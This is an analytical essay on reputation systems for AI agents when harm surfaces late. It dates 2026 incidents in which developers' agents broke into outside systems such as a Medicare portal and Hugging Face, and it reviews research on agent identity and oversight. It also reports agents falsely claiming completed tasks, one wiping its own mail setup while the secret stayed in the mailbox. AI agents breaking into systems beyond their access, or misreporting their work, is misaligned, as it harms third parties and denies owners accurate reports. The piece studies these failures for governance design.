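A lender or an eBay buyer usually knows of a loss before anyone else and can report it. AI agents broke into outside computer systems in three dated incidents from 2026, and in two of them the agents' developer found the harm first and then told the victims. The agents were running in their developers' own training and tests, without paying clients, but they affected real organisations.

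| Incident | Act | Developer traced it | Victim knew | Public knew | Days from act to tracing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, earliest of three break-ins | April | 24 July | 27 July | 30 July | 85–114 |
| OpenAI, Australian Medicare portal | 19 June | by 12 August | 10 September (email sent) | 24 September | up to 54 |
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | by 16 July | 16 July (attack), 21 July (OpenAI's role) | 7–9 |

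The Medicare dates come mainly from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and messages tabled in the Australian parliament. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026), Prime Minister Anthony Albanese dated the breach to 18 June, but it happened early on 19 June in Australian time. The Tribune's *Anthropic reports its AI models breached production systems of three organizations* gives most of the Anthropic dates and the date of OpenAI's public disclosure about Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The other Hugging Face dates are from OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026).

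Jose and Thomas (2026) report in *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* that Google and Meta have also disclosed cases of their agents accessing outside systems. The article gives no dates for those incidents, so the table leaves them out.

### Where the time went

OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, 83 days after the act. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident within 54 days of the act, at least 29 days before the email. The email went to an inbox for security tips from the public, where staff first read it almost 36 hours later, on day 84. The prime minister's office learned of the incident nine days after the email. OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and said it should have handled its response better. Anthropic, by contrast, contacted the affected organisations three days after identifying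 its incidents, although it could reach only two of the three.

In Sirur and Muller's model of slow news, the victim of a cheat is the first to spread word of it. In the Medicare case, the operator knew first and could choose when to tell. No reputation score was at stake there, but a platform whose score gave a failure less weight as time passed since the act would reward operators for reporting late. With a half-life of 69 days, another 29 days of silence removes a quarter of a failure's remaining weight, and with a half-life of seven days it removes 94%. Dating the harm from the operator's report removes this reward, though an operator that discounts the future would still prefer a later penalty. A separate penalty for each day between discovery and notice could offset that preference.

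OpenAI's account of the damage also changed. In its email, the company said its review had found no evidence of access to credentials. Eighteen days later, it listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved, in a statement that IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reproduces in part. An estimate of the harm made on the day of the email and never updated would have been too low.

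How long each harm stayed hidden depended largely on when somebody looked. Hugging Face noticed the attack on its own systems within days. OpenAI then reviewed its earlier runs and found the Australian activity. Anthropic began reviewing its own tests two days after OpenAI's disclosure and identified its three incidents the next day, after at least 84 days without such a review. These cases resemble the version of the date script that corrupts records from the first step, so they provide little evidence about a fault that does no damage until a new kind of input arrives.

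### What a fading score would have kept

The next table shows how much weight each harm would have had if a record had dated it to the day of the act. The delay is the number of days from the act until someone outside the developer could first have attributed the harm to the developer. That point was OpenAI's disclosure for Hugging Face, the first reading of the email for Medicare, and Anthropic's notice to the victims.

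| Incident | Days | Weight, 69-day half-life | Weight, 7-day half-life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 8–10 | 90–92% | 37–45% |
| Medicare portal | 84 | 43% | 0.02% |
| Anthropic, earliest | 88–117 | 31–41% | under 0.02% |

Bhardwaj's default half-life for software add-ons is 69 days, and a seven-day half-life is close to λ = 0.9 per day. By the time any outsider could record them, all three incidents would still carry some weight under the 69-day half-life, but two would have almost none under the seven-day one.

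Even if the incidents had kept their full weight, they would barely have lowered a score that counts successes. O'Neill and Ghaffary report in *Anthropic AI models hacked 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* that Anthropic found its three incidents among 141,006 test runs, about one in 47,000. If every other run counts as a success and no result loses weight over time, the beta score is 0.99997. Each break-in would have to count as much as about 5,200 ordinary failures to lower the score to 0.9. When harm is this rare, the score depends far more on the weight a designer gives to severity than on the half-life.

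### Why disclosed incidents are a biased sample

A list of known incidents leaves out undiscovered harms, which tend to have the longest delays. Suppose that discovery takes 200 days on average, that the chance of discovery is the same each day, and that harmful acts were spread evenly over the past 180 days. By now people would have found about a third of them, with an average delay of 52 days. An analyst who relied on the known cases would estimate the average delay at about a quarter of its true length.

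Other biases are harder to measure. Both developers kept logs that they could search months later, but a small operator without logs might never discover a similar break-in. Neither Anthropic nor the two victims it reached had noticed anything, so without the review there would have been no incident to list. The public list may also be missing short delays, because a firm that catches an intruding agent within an hour may fix the problem and tell nobody.

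The three delays are not independent either, because the Hugging Face attack prompted both reviews that found the other two incidents. If the attack had happened a month later, the other two delays might well have been a month longer. The cases show that an agent's harm can stay hidden for around three months at well-resourced companies, but they cannot be used to estimate an average for D.

### Tasks reported as done

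Harm can also stay hidden when an agent falsely reports success. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave six agents email accounts, chat, file storage and the ability to run commands, and had twenty researchers test them for two weeks. The agents ran on Kimi K2.5 or Claude Opus 4.6. In several of the study's eleven failure cases, an agent reported that it had completed a task when the state of the system showed that it had not.

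In one case, a researcher asked an agent that belonged to someone else to delete an email containing a secret. The agent had no tool for deleting email. After the researcher approved a drastic alternative, the agent wiped its own local mail set-up and reported that the secret was gone. The owner then checked the mailbox on the provider's website and found the email still there. The agent later posted its account of the episode on a social network for AI agents. The next day the researchers heard that another agent had put it on a list of offenders for accessing and deleting confidential information. The list was an informal reputation record, and it was wrong about the deletion.

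In another case, a researcher asked an agent to keep checking a file. The agent started two background programs with no instruction to stop, then reported that the set-up was complete. Each program uses computing resources until someone ends it, so the cost accumulates. If an agent left one more program running every day, the owner would have paid for 55 program-days by day 10 and 3,570 by day 84. A delay 8.4 times as long would make the cost about 65 times as high.

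A client that rates work by the agent's own report would record both jobs as successes. But unlike the date script's fault, these failures were visible on delivery to anyone who checked the mailbox or the list of running programs. A client that inspected the system every 30 steps would find a false report after 15 steps on average. Shapira and colleagues aimed to show that such failures can occur and did not estimate how often they do. They also gave strangers direct access to the agents, against the software makers' advice, so a more careful installation might avoid some of the failures.

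### The argument from changeable identity

When a late harm finally surfaces, the agent that bears the name may no longer be the one that did the work. Hu, Rong and Van Kleek (2026), in *Dissociative Identity*, a conference paper, argue that reputation is therefore the wrong tool for governing language-model agents. They describe reputation as a loop in which others observe conduct, record it, and reward or punish it, which changes later conduct. The loop depends on eight conditions:

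- the rated party keeps the same identity
- its past behaviour predicts its future behaviour
- the same parties meet repeatedly
- both the rated party and the community remember what happened
- others can observe its conduct
- it finds a bad reputation costly
- a new identity is expensive
- others learn from seeing it punished

Hu and colleagues argue that language-model agents do not meet these conditions for four reasons. An agent combines a model, instructions, tools and memory, and its operator can replace any of them without changing the agent's name. A different prompt can change its behaviour sharply. Its memory is separate from the model, so an operator can erase something the agent has learned, and outsiders can plant false memories. Anyone with access can also copy or replace an agent at almost no cost. A rating therefore attaches to an identifier, such as a registered name, while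 the agent's behaviour depends on its current configuration.

This gap allows models to be swapped and names to be discarded. It also lets a rival copy a trusted agent's behaviour, alter the copy, and benefit from the resemblance. Hu and colleagues conclude that reputation is "structurally inapplicable" to such agents. They propose restricting and monitoring agents as they act instead of rating them afterwards.

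One result they cite suggests a less absolute conclusion. Nowak and Sigmund showed that reputation-based cooperation can last only if the probability of knowing another party's reputation exceeds the cost of helping divided by its benefit. If the cost is 1 and the benefit is 3, agents need to know reputations in more than a third of their dealings. Cooperation could then survive even if configuration changes made many records useless, provided agents could tell which ones. An outdated record that still looks valid does more damage than a missing one, because it leads clients to trust the wrong agent.

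### Expiring the evidence when a part changes

Mittal's rule that a change of model voids earlier evidence partly addresses the argument. Hu and colleagues themselves propose a similar rule, which would cryptographically tie an agent's identity to its configuration so that any change to the model, prompt, tools or memory resets its reputation. They acknowledge that the question of how small a change should count is unsolved.

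Late harm makes that problem worse. Suppose a fault surfaces 50 jobs after delivery and the chance of a reset is the same after every job. If that chance is 1%, the configuration that caused the fault is still in use by then 61% of the time. If it is 5%, the figure is 8%. An agent whose memory changes with every job would never keep a record. A workable rule would have to ignore most memory changes and void evidence only when tests show that a change affects behaviour.

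The same modularity could help clients learn about faults found in other agents, though Hu and colleagues do not pursue this. They cite a 2025 index in which most agents relied on three families of models. If a fault that appears late in one agent comes from its model, clients of every other agent using that model could learn of it from a record kept by model version. Human reputation has no comparable feature, because one accountant's carelessness is little evidence about other accountants. But a record by component would be incomplete, because some faults arise only from a particular combination of model, prompt and tools.

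### Charging the owner

Hu and colleagues accept that, for services with an identifiable operator, a penalty can work by deterring an agent's owner even if it does not deter the agent. They argue that this fails when long chains of delegation leave a person to take the blame for conduct they could not control, and when an agent has no owner. They expect both situations to become more common.

The dated incidents all belong to the easier group, agents with a known operator, since OpenAI and Anthropic could both identify their own runs. This is weak evidence about agents in general, because incidents with no identifiable operator are less likely to be listed. But when an agent has a known owner, the owner's deposits and liability can provide the deterrent that the agent lacks.

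Hu and colleagues also cite a proof by Cheng and Friedman that no useful reputation rule can resist fake identities if it treats all identities alike. The proof doesn't apply to a platform that requires a deposit or a verified owner, because such a platform doesn't treat all identities alike. Hu and colleagues concede that large deposits could make fake identities unprofitable, but they regard this as economic regulation rather than reputation. That distinction matters little to a designer who wants to deter late harm. It matters more for prediction, because an owner's record is a weaker guide to how one particular agent will do its next job.

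### Separate records for separate tasks

Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *AgentReputation*, propose keeping a separate record, or card, for each kind of work. Each entry lists the agent, task, method of checking, outcome, strength of the check and time, with a further field for later disputes, reversals and penalties. Within a card, recent and strongly checked results count for more. Agents also post collateral that they can lose for poor work.

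In one example, a client needs a security audit and two agents are available. The first has done 500 debugging jobs with a 92% success rate. The second has done 50 debugging jobs at 88% and 30 security audits at 85%, and expert reviewers had checked its audits. A single score would probably rank the first agent higher, while separate cards for each type of work rank the second higher.

This helps with differences between tasks but does little about changes in an agent's identity. The entry has no separate field for the model version, so the 30 audits could describe a model that the operator has since replaced. Splitting the record also leaves less evidence on each card. With 30 audits, an observed rate of 85% is compatible with a true rate from about 68% to 94%. If an agent does five kinds of work in equal amounts and its operator replaces the model every 100 jobs, each card can hold at most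 20 jobs by the current version.

The field for later disputes is the most useful part of the framework for late harm, because it lets a client link the failure at step 50 to the original job. Chishti and colleagues do not specify whether a reversal counts from the date of the job or the date of the dispute. Their framework is conceptual, and they report no experiments.

None of these replies justifies attaching a single permanent score to a name. The case for records tied to a configuration and an owner is stronger, and late harm is a reason to keep them. Hu and colleagues prefer monitoring that compares an agent's actions with its declared specification as it acts, but the date script would pass such a check until the new supplier's records arrived. They themselves interpret the RepuNet experiments as showing that reputation works when identities and configurations stay fixed.

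### Who could enforce such records

A rule that voids evidence after a model change works only if someone can see the change. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a Gradient Institute report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) sort deployments by how much governance the agents share. The report describes risks and controls and identifies who can act on each, but makes no policy recommendations.

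| Tier | Common governance | What it would mean for late harm |
|---|---|---|
| Singular | one organisation governs every agent | it can log every model change and search old runs |
| Federated | several organisations accept shared rules | the rules can require members to declare changes and report harm |
| Open | no central authority | a victim depends on public channels and on the operator's willingness to tell |

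The last column, which applies the tiers to the problem of delay, is not part of the report. If the three firms that share the database in the coding case adopted common rules, they would belong to the federated tier. Those rules could give the billing firm the right to file a complaint about a script it never bought. The Medicare incident, in which the victim depended on an email to a public inbox, is closer to the open tier.

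Reid and colleagues advise organisations to identify the tier of each system, choose controls to match, govern it continuously, and recognise the limits of their reach. A firm's dashboard, for example, cannot show harm inside another firm's systems. They warn that failures can emerge between agents where no single organisation's controls apply, and that oversight work can grow faster than people can intervene. A cascade of failures across firms presents both problems. Their analysis excludes cases where a person breaks the agreed rules, so it does not cover an operator that knows of a harm and conceals it.

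### What agent registries record about time

Registries for agents already operate in the open tier, but they barely account for time. Mittal compared the formats that two common standards, the Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent, use to advertise agents' skills. Neither format has a field for how recent a claim is, how reliable the agent has been, or what evidence supports the claim.

ERC-8004, a standard for registering agents and their reputations on the Ethereum blockchain, does keep a history. According to Hu and colleagues, it ties that history to a wallet address, so an operator can replace the agent behind the address and keep the reputation. The blockchain records when each entry was written. If a harm surfaces late, this timestamp gives the date of the report, and a reader can learn the date of the act only if the entry states it.

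The Medicare incident shows why a registry needs more than one date for each incident. It would need 19 June to identify which version of the model acted, and therefore whether the failure is evidence about the version now in use. It would need 12 August to judge how promptly the operator reported what it knew. Any penalty that fades over time would need to start on 10 September, because one that started on 19 June would have lost more than half its weight before anyone at Services Australia read the email.
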